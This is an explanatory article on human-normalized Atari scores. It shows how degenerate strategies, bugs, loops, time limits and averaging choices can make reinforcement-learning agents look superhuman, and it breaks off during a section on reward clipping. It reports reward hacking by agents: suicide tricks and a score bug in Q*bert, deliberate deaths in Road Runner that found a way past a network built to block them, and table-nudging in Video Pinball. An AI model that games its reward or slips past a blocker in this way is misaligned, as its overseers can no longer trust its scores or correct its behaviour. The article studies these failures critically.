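# Human-normalized scores and the non-human strategies they can hide

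## What a human-normalized score measures and what it leaves out

A human-normalized score (HNS) rates how well an AI system plays a game on a scale where random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100%. Researchers commonly call an agent superhuman once it passes 100%, but strictly this means only that the agent got more points than the chosen human reference. The score does not measure how the agent got those points.

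Researchers wanted such a scale because they test one learning method on dozens of Atari games, and each game scores points differently. Thirty points is close to a professional's average in Breakout but far below the score of about 2,000 that a player pressing buttons at random gets in Centipede.

### Learning from the screen and the score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by acting and collecting rewards. At each step the agent observes its situation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, writes it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. An episode is one play of a game, from the start to game over or a time limit.

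An agent is trained to maximize its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Its strategy is the pattern a person would describe after watching the trained agent, such as "it hides in the corner and shoots". The training signal doesn't include the strategy, so two strategies with the same expected total are equally good for training purposes.

Most Atari research runs on the Arcade Learning Environment, a software package that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). It is built around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent receives the game screen, 160 by 210 pixels at 60 frames a second, and responds with one of 18 actions, which are nine joystick positions, each with the button pressed or not. The reward is normally the number of points gained since the last frame.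 Bellemare and colleagues liked these games partly because commercial designers had made them for people to enjoy, so researchers could not have designed them to favor a particular algorithm. Bellemare and colleagues also let researchers cap episode length, because in Tennis an agent could otherwise play forever by never serving.

### The formula and its two reference points

Write A for the agent's average score in a game, R for the average of a random player and H for that of the human reference. Then

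$$\text{HNS} = 100\% \times \frac{A - R}{H - R}$$

An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative human-normalized score. A score of 200% means that the agent beat random play by twice as much as the human did, which is not the same as earning twice as many points.

Bellemare and colleagues had already described the general method, which is to subtract a low reference score from the agent's score and divide by the difference between the high and low reference scores. They considered using human scores as the high reference but had doubts, because people often play without trying to maximize their score and also bring knowledge to a game that an agent starts without. Their own human scores, for a handful of games, came from a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600.

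In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues compared the deep Q-network (DQN), a Google DeepMind neural network that learned 49 games from pixels and score, with a professional games tester. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and the average score over those episodes became H. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at normal speed and without sound, and could not pause, save or reload. DQN also played without sound, for 30 episodes of up to five minutes, but it had practiced each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play.

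Mnih and colleagues measured R, the zero point of the scale, with an agent that chose a random action ten times a second and repeated it between choices. Ten presses a second is about the fastest a person can press the fire button, and they did not want inhumanly fast shooting to inflate R in a few shooting games. The limit made little difference, since letting the random agent choose on every frame instead changed DQN's normalized score by more than 5% in only six of the games.

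So a score of 100% here means only that the agent matched one professional's score over five minutes of play, after that person had spent two hours with the game. Using a different person as the reference can change the percentages drastically. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the best learning agent of the 2012 benchmark averaged 665 points and random play averaged 108. The agent's HNS is about 1,160% when measured against the beginner's 156 points, but less than 3% against the professional tester's 20,182.

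The formula also assumes that the human beats the random player, which is not guaranteed. In Atlantis, the random agent of the 2012 benchmark averaged 33,058 points, more than the professional tester's 29,028 three years later. With these scores, H − R is negative, so better play produces a lower HNS. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) divides by the absolute value |H − R| instead. Better play then raises the score, but the human would score −100% instead of 100%. The reference table in *Atari-5* (2022) lists random play in Atlantis at 12,850, and with that figure H − R is positive.

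The formula is still in common use. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, compare pairs of agents across 26 games by dividing the difference between their scores by H − R (R cancels out of the numerator). Papers differ on how to interpret a value above 100%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* takes it to suggest superhuman ability. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) treats 100% of an average human score as human-level and reserves "superhuman" for results above the best human score. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) goes further and replaces H with the world record.

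### Ratings, percentiles and lap times

Many claims of superhuman performance use measures other than a human-normalized score. In chess, Go and many online games, an agent earns a rating from its results against rated opponents. Under the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 0.91 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Other claims use a percentile, which is the share of ranked human players whom the agent outranks. Claims about racing usually compare the agent's lap time with those of good human drivers.

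None of these measures uses a random player as its zero point, and their numbers can't be converted into one another. An agent at the 99th percentile of players is not "at 99%" in the HNS sense. A lap one percent faster than the human record may be a huge achievement or a trivial one, depending on how close the best drivers' times are. A rating depends on which opponents were available. Like HNS, all of these measures are calculated from outcomes (points, wins, seconds) and leave out the play that led to them. The argument below therefore applies to them too, although the arithmetic is specific to HNS.

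### Centipede with the joystick held still

In Centipede, the player steers a small shooter around the bottom of the screen and fires upward at a centipede winding down through a field of mushrooms. Other creatures attack from the sides and above. It looks like a game of aiming and dodging.

Now take a policy that does neither. It selects "up-right-fire" in every frame, whatever is on the screen, and it scores 12,890 points. The professional tester of 2015 averaged 11,963. Random play scores about 2,091 (the table in *Atari-5* has 2,090.87), so

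$$\text{HNS} = 100\% \times \frac{12{,}890 - 2{,}091}{11{,}963 - 2{,}091} = 100\% \times \frac{10{,}799}{9{,}872} \approx 109\%$$

*Atari-5* lists a slightly higher human score for Centipede, 12,017, which still gives this policy an HNS of 109%. By the usual convention, that is superhuman. A person could reproduce the policy by taping down the joystick and the button, without looking at the screen. DQN, which used the screen and had 38 days of practice, scored below 8,400, an HNS of a little over 60%.

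Bellemare and colleagues had found a similar result earlier, when they tried every constant action in every game as a sanity check on their learning agents. In Centipede, the best constant action scored 16,527, while the strongest of their five learning agents scored 8,804. Their set-up differed from the later ones in details such as how often the agent acts, so the gap between 12,890 and 16,527 is hard to interpret. On the 2015 reference points, 16,527 is a human-normalized score of about 146%.

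The clearest explanation of why this strategy works comes from programs short enough to read. In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) produced players by randomly mutating small programs and keeping any offspring that scored at least as well as its parent. One program from early in the Centipede run ignored the pixels and could only output down-left-and-fire, so it drove the shooter into the bottom left corner and kept firing. Most enemies do not reach that corner, so it is safer on average than any other position, and steady fire from there hits enough enemies for the points to add up. Later programs stepped aside when an enemy approached, but most then went back to the same routine. The evolved Centipede players averaged 24,708 points, a human-normalized score of roughly 229%.

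Selecting policies by their total episode score makes such an outcome likely. The search can easily find a constant action by chance. A policy that responds to the screen outscores staying in the corner only once it responds well, and the search drops the half-competent versions along the way because they score less. Wilson and colleagues found their results disconcerting and wrote that agents like these do not seem to have learned about the game.

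In some games, an agent can outscore others by doing nothing. In Tennis and in Double Dunk, a basketball game, a player who loses a point gets a negative reward. Bellemare and colleagues found that the no-action policy beat all their learning agents in both games, because it never really started to play and finished on zero. In Tennis, the professional tester lost by 8.9 points on average and random play loses by about 24, so not playing has an HNS of nearly 160%. In Double Dunk, the reference scores in *Atari-5* are −18.55 for random play and −16.4 for the human. These are only 2.15 points apart, so a score of zero gives an HNS of about 860%.

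### Many policies, one number

A stronger human reference than a tester with two hours of practice would lower these percentages, but it would not fix the underlying problem, which arises before any human score enters the calculation.

A policy playing the game produces episodes, each a long sequence of screens and actions. Adding up the rewards gives each episode a total, averaging the totals gives A, and the formula converts A into the HNS, a percentage. The addition discards almost all the information about how the agent played. Two episodes with the same total may differ in everything else, including when the points came, whether the targets were hard or easy, and whether the agent dodged or sat still. Averaging then removes the difference between an agent that scores consistently and one that alternates between very high and very low totals.

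Pong has far more possible sequences of play than possible scores. The first side to reach 21 points wins, and, as Lu and colleagues explain, the result of an episode is the difference in points, from −21 to 21. That allows at most 43 values. An agent that chooses 15 times a second, as DQN did, makes 4,500 choices in five minutes. Each time, the paddle can go up, go down or stay, so there are 3^4500 possible sequences of movement, a number with more than 2,000 digits. Most of those sequences lose badly, but every policy that always reaches a perfect 21 gets the same HNS, however it plays.

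The last step, normalizing, neither adds to the loss nor makes it good. Multiplied out, the formula is a straight line in A:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{A}{H - R} - \frac{R}{H - R}$$

R and H are constants for a given game, so the formula shifts the score and rescales it. For Centipede, it subtracts 2,091 and counts each remaining 98.72 points as one percent. Anyone who knows the two constants can convert 109% back to a score of about 12,890, but can't work out the policy from that score. A careful player who dodged, aimed and averaged 12,890 would tie with the taped-down joystick. They would still be tied if H became the world record, because both results would shrink by the same factor.

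HNS is still useful for comparing learning algorithms by the points they collect, since points were the objective and the scale makes them comparable across games. But it can mislead people who infer a skill from the number. "Better than a professional at Centipede" suggests a player who sees threats and avoids them, and who would cope if the game changed a little. An HNS of 109% is equally consistent with that kind of play and with a policy that ignores the screen.

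### What can lie behind a high score

The differences that a high HNS can conceal fall into four broad kinds.

A degenerate strategy gets its score while skipping most of what the task was meant to require, such as staying in the corner in Centipede or never serving the ball in Tennis. An exploit goes further and uses a bug or loophole in the game, the simulator or the scoring code. The Atari games Q\*bert and Video Pinball have loops and bugs that can be used to raise the score.

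An agent that uses a *shortcut* appears to play the game normally, but its actions depend on a cue that accompanies the right action during training without being the reason the action is right. It scores the same as an agent that responds to the reason itself, until someone changes the game so that the cue and the reason no longer occur together.

An agent may play as people do but have physical or interface advantages, such as faster reactions, steadier control or better access to information. Mnih and colleagues tried to limit these advantages by turning off the sound for everyone and slowing the random player to human button speed. Other set-ups allow them. One agent in the 2012 benchmark read all 1,024 bits of the console's memory directly instead of looking at the screen. In Boxing it averaged 44 points, compared with 15.5 for the best screen-reading agent, though over all the games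 it did no better than the others.

Sometimes the agent has found a new and legitimate way to play. DQN's best-known feat was in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall first, so that the ball slipped behind it and destroyed bricks from the back. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) presents this as surprisingly far-sighted play. The strategy seems unobjectionable, since the agent is pursuing the game's goal and doing it well.

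These categories are not always easy to separate. In Kung-Fu Master, a side-scrolling fighting game, Wilson and colleagues evolved programs that averaged 57,400 points, against the professional tester's 22,736. The program they examined did little except crouch and punch, with some sideways movement, and it chose the punch mostly based on the average brightness of one color channel. Crouching keeps the fighter under half of the bullets, and the punch is enough to clear the enemies, so the strategy is less degenerate than it sounds when compared with the corner in Centipede. One of the researchers repeated the crouching punch by hand, beat the score he got from playing normally, and now uses only that attack.

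## How baselines, time limits and averages decide what counts as superhuman

Many different policies can get the same human-normalized score. The score also depends on which human result researchers set at 100%, how long they let an episode run and how they combine dozens of games into one figure. Changing any of these can change whether an agent counts as superhuman, even if it plays exactly as before.

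### A tester's average or a world record

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, collected human world records for 58 Atari games and put them on the usual scale, where random play is 0% and the professional tester's average is 100%. The records had a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. The published scores of Rainbow, a successor to DQN that combines six improvements, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%. Rainbow was therefore superhuman in a typical game by the usual convention, but the median human record was more than 20 times as far above random play as Rainbow's median score.

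Toromanoff and colleagues then made the world record the new 100%. If W is the record, an agent's new score is its old HNS divided by the record's HNS:

$$\frac{A - R}{W - R} = \frac{A - R}{H - R} \div \frac{W - R}{H - R}$$

In a game where the record is a human-normalized score of 4,400%, an agent that scores 200% would score about 4.5% with the record as the baseline. When Rainbow's published scores were recalculated against the records, using the same episodes, their median was 4.20% and their mean was 24.10%, and Rainbow remained superhuman in only two games.

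A world-record baseline understates an agent's skill relative to humans, because a record is the best result from many attempts by dedicated players, whereas an agent's score is an average over episodes. An agent that played as well as the record holder does on an ordinary day would still score below 100%. Using the tester's average instead overstates the agent's skill, because the tester had only two hours of practice.

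Even the tester's average varies between papers. The 2015 DQN paper gave the tester 20,182 points in Seaquest, but Lu and colleagues' reference table, which they attribute to that paper, has 42,054.7. An agent with 30,000 points would have an HNS of about 149% with the lower figure and 71% with the higher one. For Elevator Action, Carnival and Air Raid, *ANO* (2026) takes human scores of exactly 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000 from an earlier paper. These look more like rough estimates than averages of recorded play.

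### How long an episode may last

Toromanoff and colleagues also scored the same agents after 5 minutes of an episode, after 30 minutes, and with no time limit. They tested Rainbow and their own agent, Rainbow-IQN. Both predict the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only its average, but Rainbow-IQN uses a newer method. All the percentages below are relative to the world records.

| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, superhuman games | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, superhuman games |
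|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

The medians barely move, because in most games the agent dies early or gets stuck, and extra time doesn't help it. The number of superhuman games grows because of a few games, such as Atlantis and the racing game Enduro, in which a trained agent never dies. If it collects c points a minute, its score after T minutes is about cT, so

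$$\text{HNS} \approx 100\% \times \frac{cT - R}{H - R}$$

and the HNS rises in a straight line with the time allowed. Suppose random play scores zero and the agent earns points exactly as fast as a human tester who survives for five minutes. The agent has an HNS of 100% after five minutes and 600% after 30, without ever playing better than the tester.

Time limits also give good agents similar scores. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, Toromanoff and colleagues found almost identical published scores for three different agents, since all three survived until time ran out. The small differences between those scores were not evidence that one algorithm was better.

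Human record holders often played for several hours, so an agent with a 30-minute limit may have no chance of matching them. Removing the limit fixes that, but then an agent that never dies will eventually pass any record, however slowly it scores. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN learned to keep playing indefinitely in all five training runs. Beating a record this way is a real achievement on the chosen score, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would compare with the record holder over the same playing time.

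Toromanoff and colleagues put their choices into a protocol called SABER, the Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning:

- Episodes have no time limit (in practice, 100 hours), but an episode ends after five minutes without any reward. This rule became necessary because a bug sometimes froze Battle Zone and Yars' Revenge, and even 20 hours of random button presses would not end the game.
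- The agent can use all 18 actions and gets no signal when it loses a life.
- The emulator uses sticky actions, which means that it sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random.
- Researchers report the average of 100 consecutive training episodes instead of the score of the best policy they found.
- They compare scores with the world records, and games that an agent can play forever count for at most 200% of the record in the mean.

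Training rules affect scores about as much as the algorithm does. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life signal, its median score against the records fell from 4.20% to 2.61% at the 30-minute limit. That 1.59-point drop is close to the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and the much older DQN when both trained under the same rules. The agent did play differently under the new rules, but a reader comparing the two published percentages could easily credit the difference to a better algorithm.

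*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 20 Atari games and scored every run over exactly 30 seconds. When episodes instead lasted until the player ran out of lives, a short instruction to survive could change both the length of the episode and the score. The fixed window removes that effect, but the scores then measure only how well a model plays for half a minute. Agents trained on one game each still came first in 14 of the 16 games where Fu and colleagues could include them.

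### A counter that restarts at one million

In Asterix, an agent that reaches one million points receives a reward of minus one million, because the score counter resets to zero and the emulator counts this as a loss. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their Rainbow agent's score climbed to one million and then appeared to collapse to random values between zero and one million, because the agent was playing almost perfectly and passing the maximum several times before it died. They found the same problem in Video Pinball and Defender.

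Score rollover can put a weaker agent ahead of a stronger one. If one agent earns 900,000 points in Asterix and another earns 1,050,000, the benchmark records 900,000 for the weaker agent but only 50,000 for the stronger, because the score rolls over at 1,000,000. With the reference scores that Lu and colleagues list for Asterix (210 for random play and 8,503.3 for the human), the weaker agent has an HNS of about 10,850% and the stronger one about 600%. This one rollover would lower the stronger agent's mean over 57 games by more than 200 percentage points.

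Rollover is hard to spot in a table of results. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists the agent MEME at 861,781 points in Asterix after 200 million frames of training and 769,804 after a billion. Rollover might explain the drop, but so might ordinary variation, since the scores have a spread of about 100,000 points or more. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ignoring any single reward below −1,000, since no game they tested gives a genuine penalty that large.

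### Mean, median, interquartile mean and capped mean

Researchers usually summarize a benchmark of 26 or 57 games in one or two numbers. The mean adds up the human-normalized scores and divides by the number of games. The median is the score of the middle game when the games are in order. For the interquartile mean (IQM), researchers drop the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the results and average the rest. For a capped mean, they count every score above some ceiling as equal to the ceiling before averaging. With a ceiling of 100%, which is common, and a floor of zero, each game counts as

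$$\text{capped HNS} = \max\{\min\{\text{HNS},\ 100\%\},\ 0\%\}$$

Suppose an agent scores exactly 100% in 56 games and 1,979% in one more, where it has found an exploit (the next section describes a real score of this size). The mean is

$$\frac{56 \times 100\% + 1{,}979\%}{57} \approx 133\%$$

The agent looks one third better than the human by its mean score, although it only ties with the human in every game but one. The median, IQM and capped mean are still 100%.

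The median and IQM have a different weakness: they can hide complete failures. In their blog post announcing Agent57 (discussed below), Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) illustrated this with two imaginary agents on 20 tasks. Agent A scores 500% on eight tasks, 200% on four and 0% on the other eight. Agent B scores 150% on every task.

| | Mean | Median | IQM | Capped mean | Tasks above 100% |
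|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 240% | 200% | 230% | 60% | 12 of 20 |
| Agent B | 150% | 150% | 150% | 100% | 20 of 20 |

Agent A scores best on three of the averages even though it learns nothing on 40% of the tasks. The capped mean reflects these failures, but it gives the same score to an agent that barely beats the human and one that is far ahead.

The choice of average can decide whether an agent counts as superhuman. The agent TWISTER, from *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), has a mean HNS of 162% over 26 games and a median of 77%, so it is superhuman by the mean but not by the median. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) includes a fuller alternative, a curve showing the share of games in which the agent exceeds each possible score. Readers can see from the curve the share of games in which the agent scores above 100% and how much of the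 benchmark it fails.

### Agent57 and its successors

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement learning agent to pass the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari set. The agent trains a family of policies, some that seek out new situations and others that concentrate on collecting points, and learns which to use in each game.

MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, beat Agent57 on the most common averages, with a mean of 5,662% against 4,766% and a median of 2,382% against 1,933%. But MuZero passed the human in only 51 of the 57 games, and its capped mean was 89.92%, against Agent57's 100%. Its score of 27,469% in the shooting game Beam Rider alone adds about 482 percentage points to its mean, while in Venture it did no better than random play.

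The same human-normalized score (HNS) can mean different things in different games. In Skiing, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give the random score as −17,098.1, the human score as −4,336.9 and the best possible score as −3,272. A perfect run has an HNS of only 108%, so an agent must play almost perfectly to pass 100%. In Beam Rider, an agent at 100% has only a tiny fraction of MuZero's HNS.

Agent57 took 78 billion frames to pass the human baseline in Skiing, or about 41 years of continuous play by Fan's conversion. The amount of training affects scores in other games too. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* lists Agent57 at 3,094 points in Alien after a billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. Using Lu and colleagues' reference scores, its HNS rises from about 42% to about 3,660%. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also reported each agent's highest average at any point in training, which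 favors lucky peaks.

Later agents raised the mean further with much less training. In *GDI*, Fan, Xiao and Huang (2021) reported a mean HNS of 9,621% after 200 million frames, twice Agent57's mean, though their median of 1,146% was lower than Agent57's. They also reported that their agent beat the human world record in 22 games. In *Learnable Behavior Control*, Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) reached a mean of 10,078% and beat the record in 24 of the 57 games within a billion frames. They treated the broken records as evidence of "real superhuman performance", since the usual baseline is far below the best human players.

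In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) compared these agents with the records across the whole benchmark, capping each game at 200% of the record. Agent57 had a capped mean of 76.26% and a median of 43.62%, while the 2023 agent had a capped mean of 76.67% and a median of 64.93%. Mean HNS more than doubled between the two agents but the capped mean rose by less than half a percentage point, so most of the gain in mean HNS must have come from games where the later agent was already far ahead of the tester, or beyond twice the world record. The higher median shows real progress in the middle of the range.

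Whether such agents fall below the human records on average again depends on how the average is calculated. Without capping the scores, Fan calculated a mean of 125.92% of the record for Agent57 and 154.27% for GDI-H3, an agent by Fan, Xiao and Huang. Both agents fall short of the record in most games, but very high scores in a few games lift their means above 100%.

### Atari results from 2025 and 2026

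Recent agents have not settled the matter, partly because many researchers now aim for faster learning instead of the highest final score. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested an agent called Wayfarer, which discovers multi-step skills such as crossing a room and then learns when to use them. They chose ten games on which progress has been slow. After 200 million frames, Wayfarer had a mean HNS of 54%, an IQM of 65% and a median of 69%. The mean is lowest because very low scores on a few games pull it down. None of the agents they compared got a positive score in Pitfall!, a jungle game.

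Agent57 had passed 100% in all ten of these games six years earlier, but it needed up to 390 times as many frames. The scores were also averaged differently. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reported Agent57's best average during training, while Lintunen and Machado averaged the scores from the final tenth of training. A reader who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that Atari agents had become worse.

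The old baseline also remains in use. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) takes its human scores from professional play and calls anything above 100% superhuman. It adds a separate score for the main goals described in each game's manual, because agents can earn high rewards without behaving like a person. *ANO* also normalizes with the tester's scores for most games, and its summary figures include the IQM, mean and median.

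### The case for keeping a modest baseline

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accepted that the tester's scores may underestimate what people can do, but defended the baseline as a mark of "reasonable performance". A baseline used that way doesn't need to match the best human. An agent that can't match a person with two hours of practice has probably failed to learn something basic about the game. The baseline also helped show that the strongest agents of 2019 failed at the same few games as their predecessors.

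A fixed baseline also makes algorithms easier to compare. Within one game, any baseline above the random score leaves the order of the agents unchanged. Researchers who keep the same reference scores can compare a new agent with ten years of published results. Switching to world records would break that continuity, and every new record would change the scale again.

This defense is weaker for averages over many games. The difference between two agents' mean HNS is their point difference in each game divided by that game's H − R, averaged over all games. The human score therefore determines how heavily each game counts, though nobody chose these weights on purpose. H − R is only 2.15 points in Double Dunk but 9,872 in Centipede, so one extra point in Double Dunk raises an agent's mean as much as about 4,600 extra points in Centipede.

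The weighting matters because agents rank differently from game to game. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) ranked eight players, including a human and a random player, using the score table from the Agent57 paper. In 15 of the 57 games the order differed substantially from the overall ranking, so giving those games more weight could change which agent ranks first. Changing the baseline can also reverse an order, even with the same games. Fan found that MuZero has a much higher median than GDI-H3 when the tester's average is set to 100%, but a lower median when the world record is set to 100%.

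## Atari scores earned through loops, bugs and loopholes

In several Atari games, trained agents have earned points by collecting one small reward over and over, triggering a bug or dying on purpose. Some of the resulting scores are far above the professional tester's.

### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and completes a level by changing the color of every platform. Enemies chase the player, and the player loses a life by hopping off the edge.

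In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained players for this game with an evolution strategy, which improves a policy by random variation and selection. Their policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters (adjustable numbers). In each round they made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy's parameters, ran each copy for one episode and ranked them by score. A weighted average of the 50 best copies became the next network.

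One of the trained agents gathers some points at the start and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until the purple spring following it is right beside it, then jumps off the pyramid. The spring jumps after it and dies. The agent loses a life, but the points for killing the enemy earn it an extra one, so it can repeat the trick again and again. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report a separate score for this strategy, so its human-normalized score is unknown.

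Another agent found a bug. After completing the first level, it hops between platforms, apparently at random. The second level never starts, but the platforms blink and the score climbs to nearly a million before the episode ends at its 25,000-step limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happens. They discovered both strategies by watching the trained agents play.

### How the average hides 22 bad episodes

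The best of their longer training runs on Q\*bert averaged 263,242 points over 30 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The reference scores in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* are 188.75 for random play and 13,455 for the tester, so

$$\text{HNS} = 100\% \times \frac{263{,}242 - 188.75}{13{,}455 - 188.75} \approx 1{,}983\%$$

(The 1,979% in the example of averages above comes from a slightly different random score.) The bug-finding agent scored low in 22 of the 30 episodes, though a reader would probably assume from such a high percentage that it beat the tester by a huge margin every time. The network was the same in every episode. Only the starting conditions differed, because each episode began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30.

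Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not list the 30 scores, but the mean and standard deviation are enough for a good estimate. Suppose that the 22 bad episodes all ended on the same score x and the eight good ones on the same score y. Then

$$\frac{22x + 8y}{30} = 263{,}242 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (y - x)\sqrt{\frac{22}{30} \times \frac{8}{30}} = 433{,}050$$

The solution is about 2,100 points for a bad episode and 981,000 for a good one. If the standard deviation was calculated by dividing by 29 instead of 30, the answers are about 6,500 and 969,000. The real scores must have varied within each group, but the higher figure is consistent with the nearly one million points reported from the bug.

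The agent's HNS is roughly 7,300% to 7,400% when it triggers the bug and between 14% and 48% when it doesn't. No episode is near the average of 1,983%, and in a typical episode the agent scores below the human tester.

The selection method may have encouraged this unreliability. Each copy played only one episode per round, so a copy that happened to trigger the bug ranked at the top even if it would have failed from most other starts.

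Results also varied widely between training runs. Two more runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, or 124% and 37% HNS. The same algorithm scores far above, slightly above or well below the tester, depending on which run a paper reports. Even the best run reaches only 11% of the world record of 2.4 million points.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player flees from the Coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the Coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that learning agents are known to find. The agent gets itself killed at a precise moment in Level 1, which makes it repeat part of that level.

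Returning to Level 1 earns the agent more points because it is already good at that level, while Level 2 takes a long time to master. But an agent that keeps returning never gets the practice that would make Level 2 worthwhile. It is stuck in a local optimum, where every small change to its play lowers the score. Saunders and colleagues think a human player would never stay stuck there, presumably because people expect a new level to become easier with practice.

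The exploit was hard to suppress. Saunders and colleagues trained a second network to block any action that was about to get the agent killed on Level 1. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without any blocking. Videos showed that the agent had found a new version of the exploit: it ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The second network had presumably seen too few examples of that position to recognize the danger. The number of deaths revealed the new exploit, but a rising score alone would have looked like progress.

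Saunders and colleagues give no score for the agents that died on purpose, so those agents' HNS is unknown. Rainbow averaged 66,593 points in Road Runner under the SABER rules, an HNS of about 850%, but that percentage doesn't show whether Rainbow died on purpose.

### Video Pinball without the flippers

A pinball player normally keeps the ball in play with two flippers at the bottom of the table. The player can also nudge the table to push the ball sideways, but too much nudging causes a "tilt", which the game penalizes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined an agent they had trained on Atari's Video Pinball with the DQN method. The agent never used the flippers and steered the ball by nudging the table.

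The agent first nudges the ball toward a pipe at the top right of the table and sends it through exactly four times. Each pass scores points, and the fourth also earns an extra ball. The agent can't earn another extra ball until it loses one, so it moves the ball to a similar pipe at the top left. Each pass through this pipe scores the same number of points and also raises a bonus that the game adds when the ball is lost. The agent bounces the ball back and forth through the left pipe indefinitely, always nudging just too gently to cause a tilt.

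The strategy depends on a lenient tilt threshold in the software. A real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong pushes, and Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that an update to the game could also stop the strategy from working. They discovered it with heatmaps that highlight the parts of the screen behind each of the network's choices, because the flippers were never highlighted. They argue that noticing this just by watching would have taken many more games.

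Lapuschkin and colleagues do not give this agent's score either, but in Video Pinball any agent that keeps the ball alive gets an enormous HNS. In Toromanoff and colleagues' table, random play scores 15,721 and the human tester 17,668, so every 19.5 points above random play add one percentage point. Without a time limit, Rainbow averaged 2,197,678 points, an HNS of about 112,000%. If the world record of over 89 million replaces the tester's score as the 100% mark, Rainbow's score is only 2.4%.

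### Loops that still beat the tester

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) also warns that in some games an agent can maximize its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal.

Toromanoff and colleagues found such loops in five games. In Bank Heist, a game about robbing banks in a maze, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to take the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. In Kangaroo, it collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next one. The team saw very similar behavior in Krull, Tutankham and Elevator Action. In some cases, the agent spent its whole training on the loop.

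The paper counts these loops among the reasons for its poor results. The scores are tiny compared with the world records, though superhuman compared with the human tester's. The table uses the paper's scores for episodes without a time limit.

| Game | Random play | Tester | Rainbow | HNS | Rainbow-IQN | HNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 1,563 | 210% | 1,412 | 189% |
| Kangaroo | 54 | 3,035 | 13,242 | 442% | 9,567 | 319% |
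| Krull | 1,567 | 2,666 | 4,697 | 285% | 9,410 | 714% |
| Tutankham | 16 | 168 | 177 | 106% | 288 | 179% |

Both agents beat the tester in all four games, though Rainbow only narrowly in Tutankham. With the world record as the baseline, the better agent scores 1.9% in Bank Heist, 0.9% in Kangaroo, 7.6% in Krull and 5.1% in Tutankham. Toromanoff and colleagues do not say which agent looped in which game, or in how many episodes, so some of these points may come from normal play.

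In the four games above, the scores are the same or nearly the same after five minutes as without a time limit, so almost all the episodes must have ended within five minutes. In the fifth game, Elevator Action, Rainbow's average rises from 13,421 points after five minutes to 85,499 after 30. That is a little more than six times as many points in six times as long, which suggests a steady loop. There is no good way to convert these scores to HNS, because Toromanoff and colleagues list no human score for the game, and the rough figure of 3,000 in *ANO* is lower than their random score of 4,387.

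Agents stay in such loops because they explore mostly by trying random actions. To leave the loop for good, an agent would have to take many unfamiliar actions in a row, and it would usually lose points along the way. Agents also lack knowledge that human players have. In River Raid, the player's aircraft can shoot a fuel container for immediate points or pick it up and fly for longer. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, agents at the time did not recognize that fuel was worth taking, so they died quickly. Rainbow still averaged 18,456 points, an HNS of 109%.

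### Why clipped rewards discourage strikes in Bowling

Some odd play comes from a difference between the points in the benchmark and the reward that the agent trains on. To use the same training settings in games with very different scoring, DQN and many later agents rely on reward clipping, which replaces each reward r with

$$r_{\text{clipped}} = \max\{-1,\ \min\{1,\ r\}\}$$

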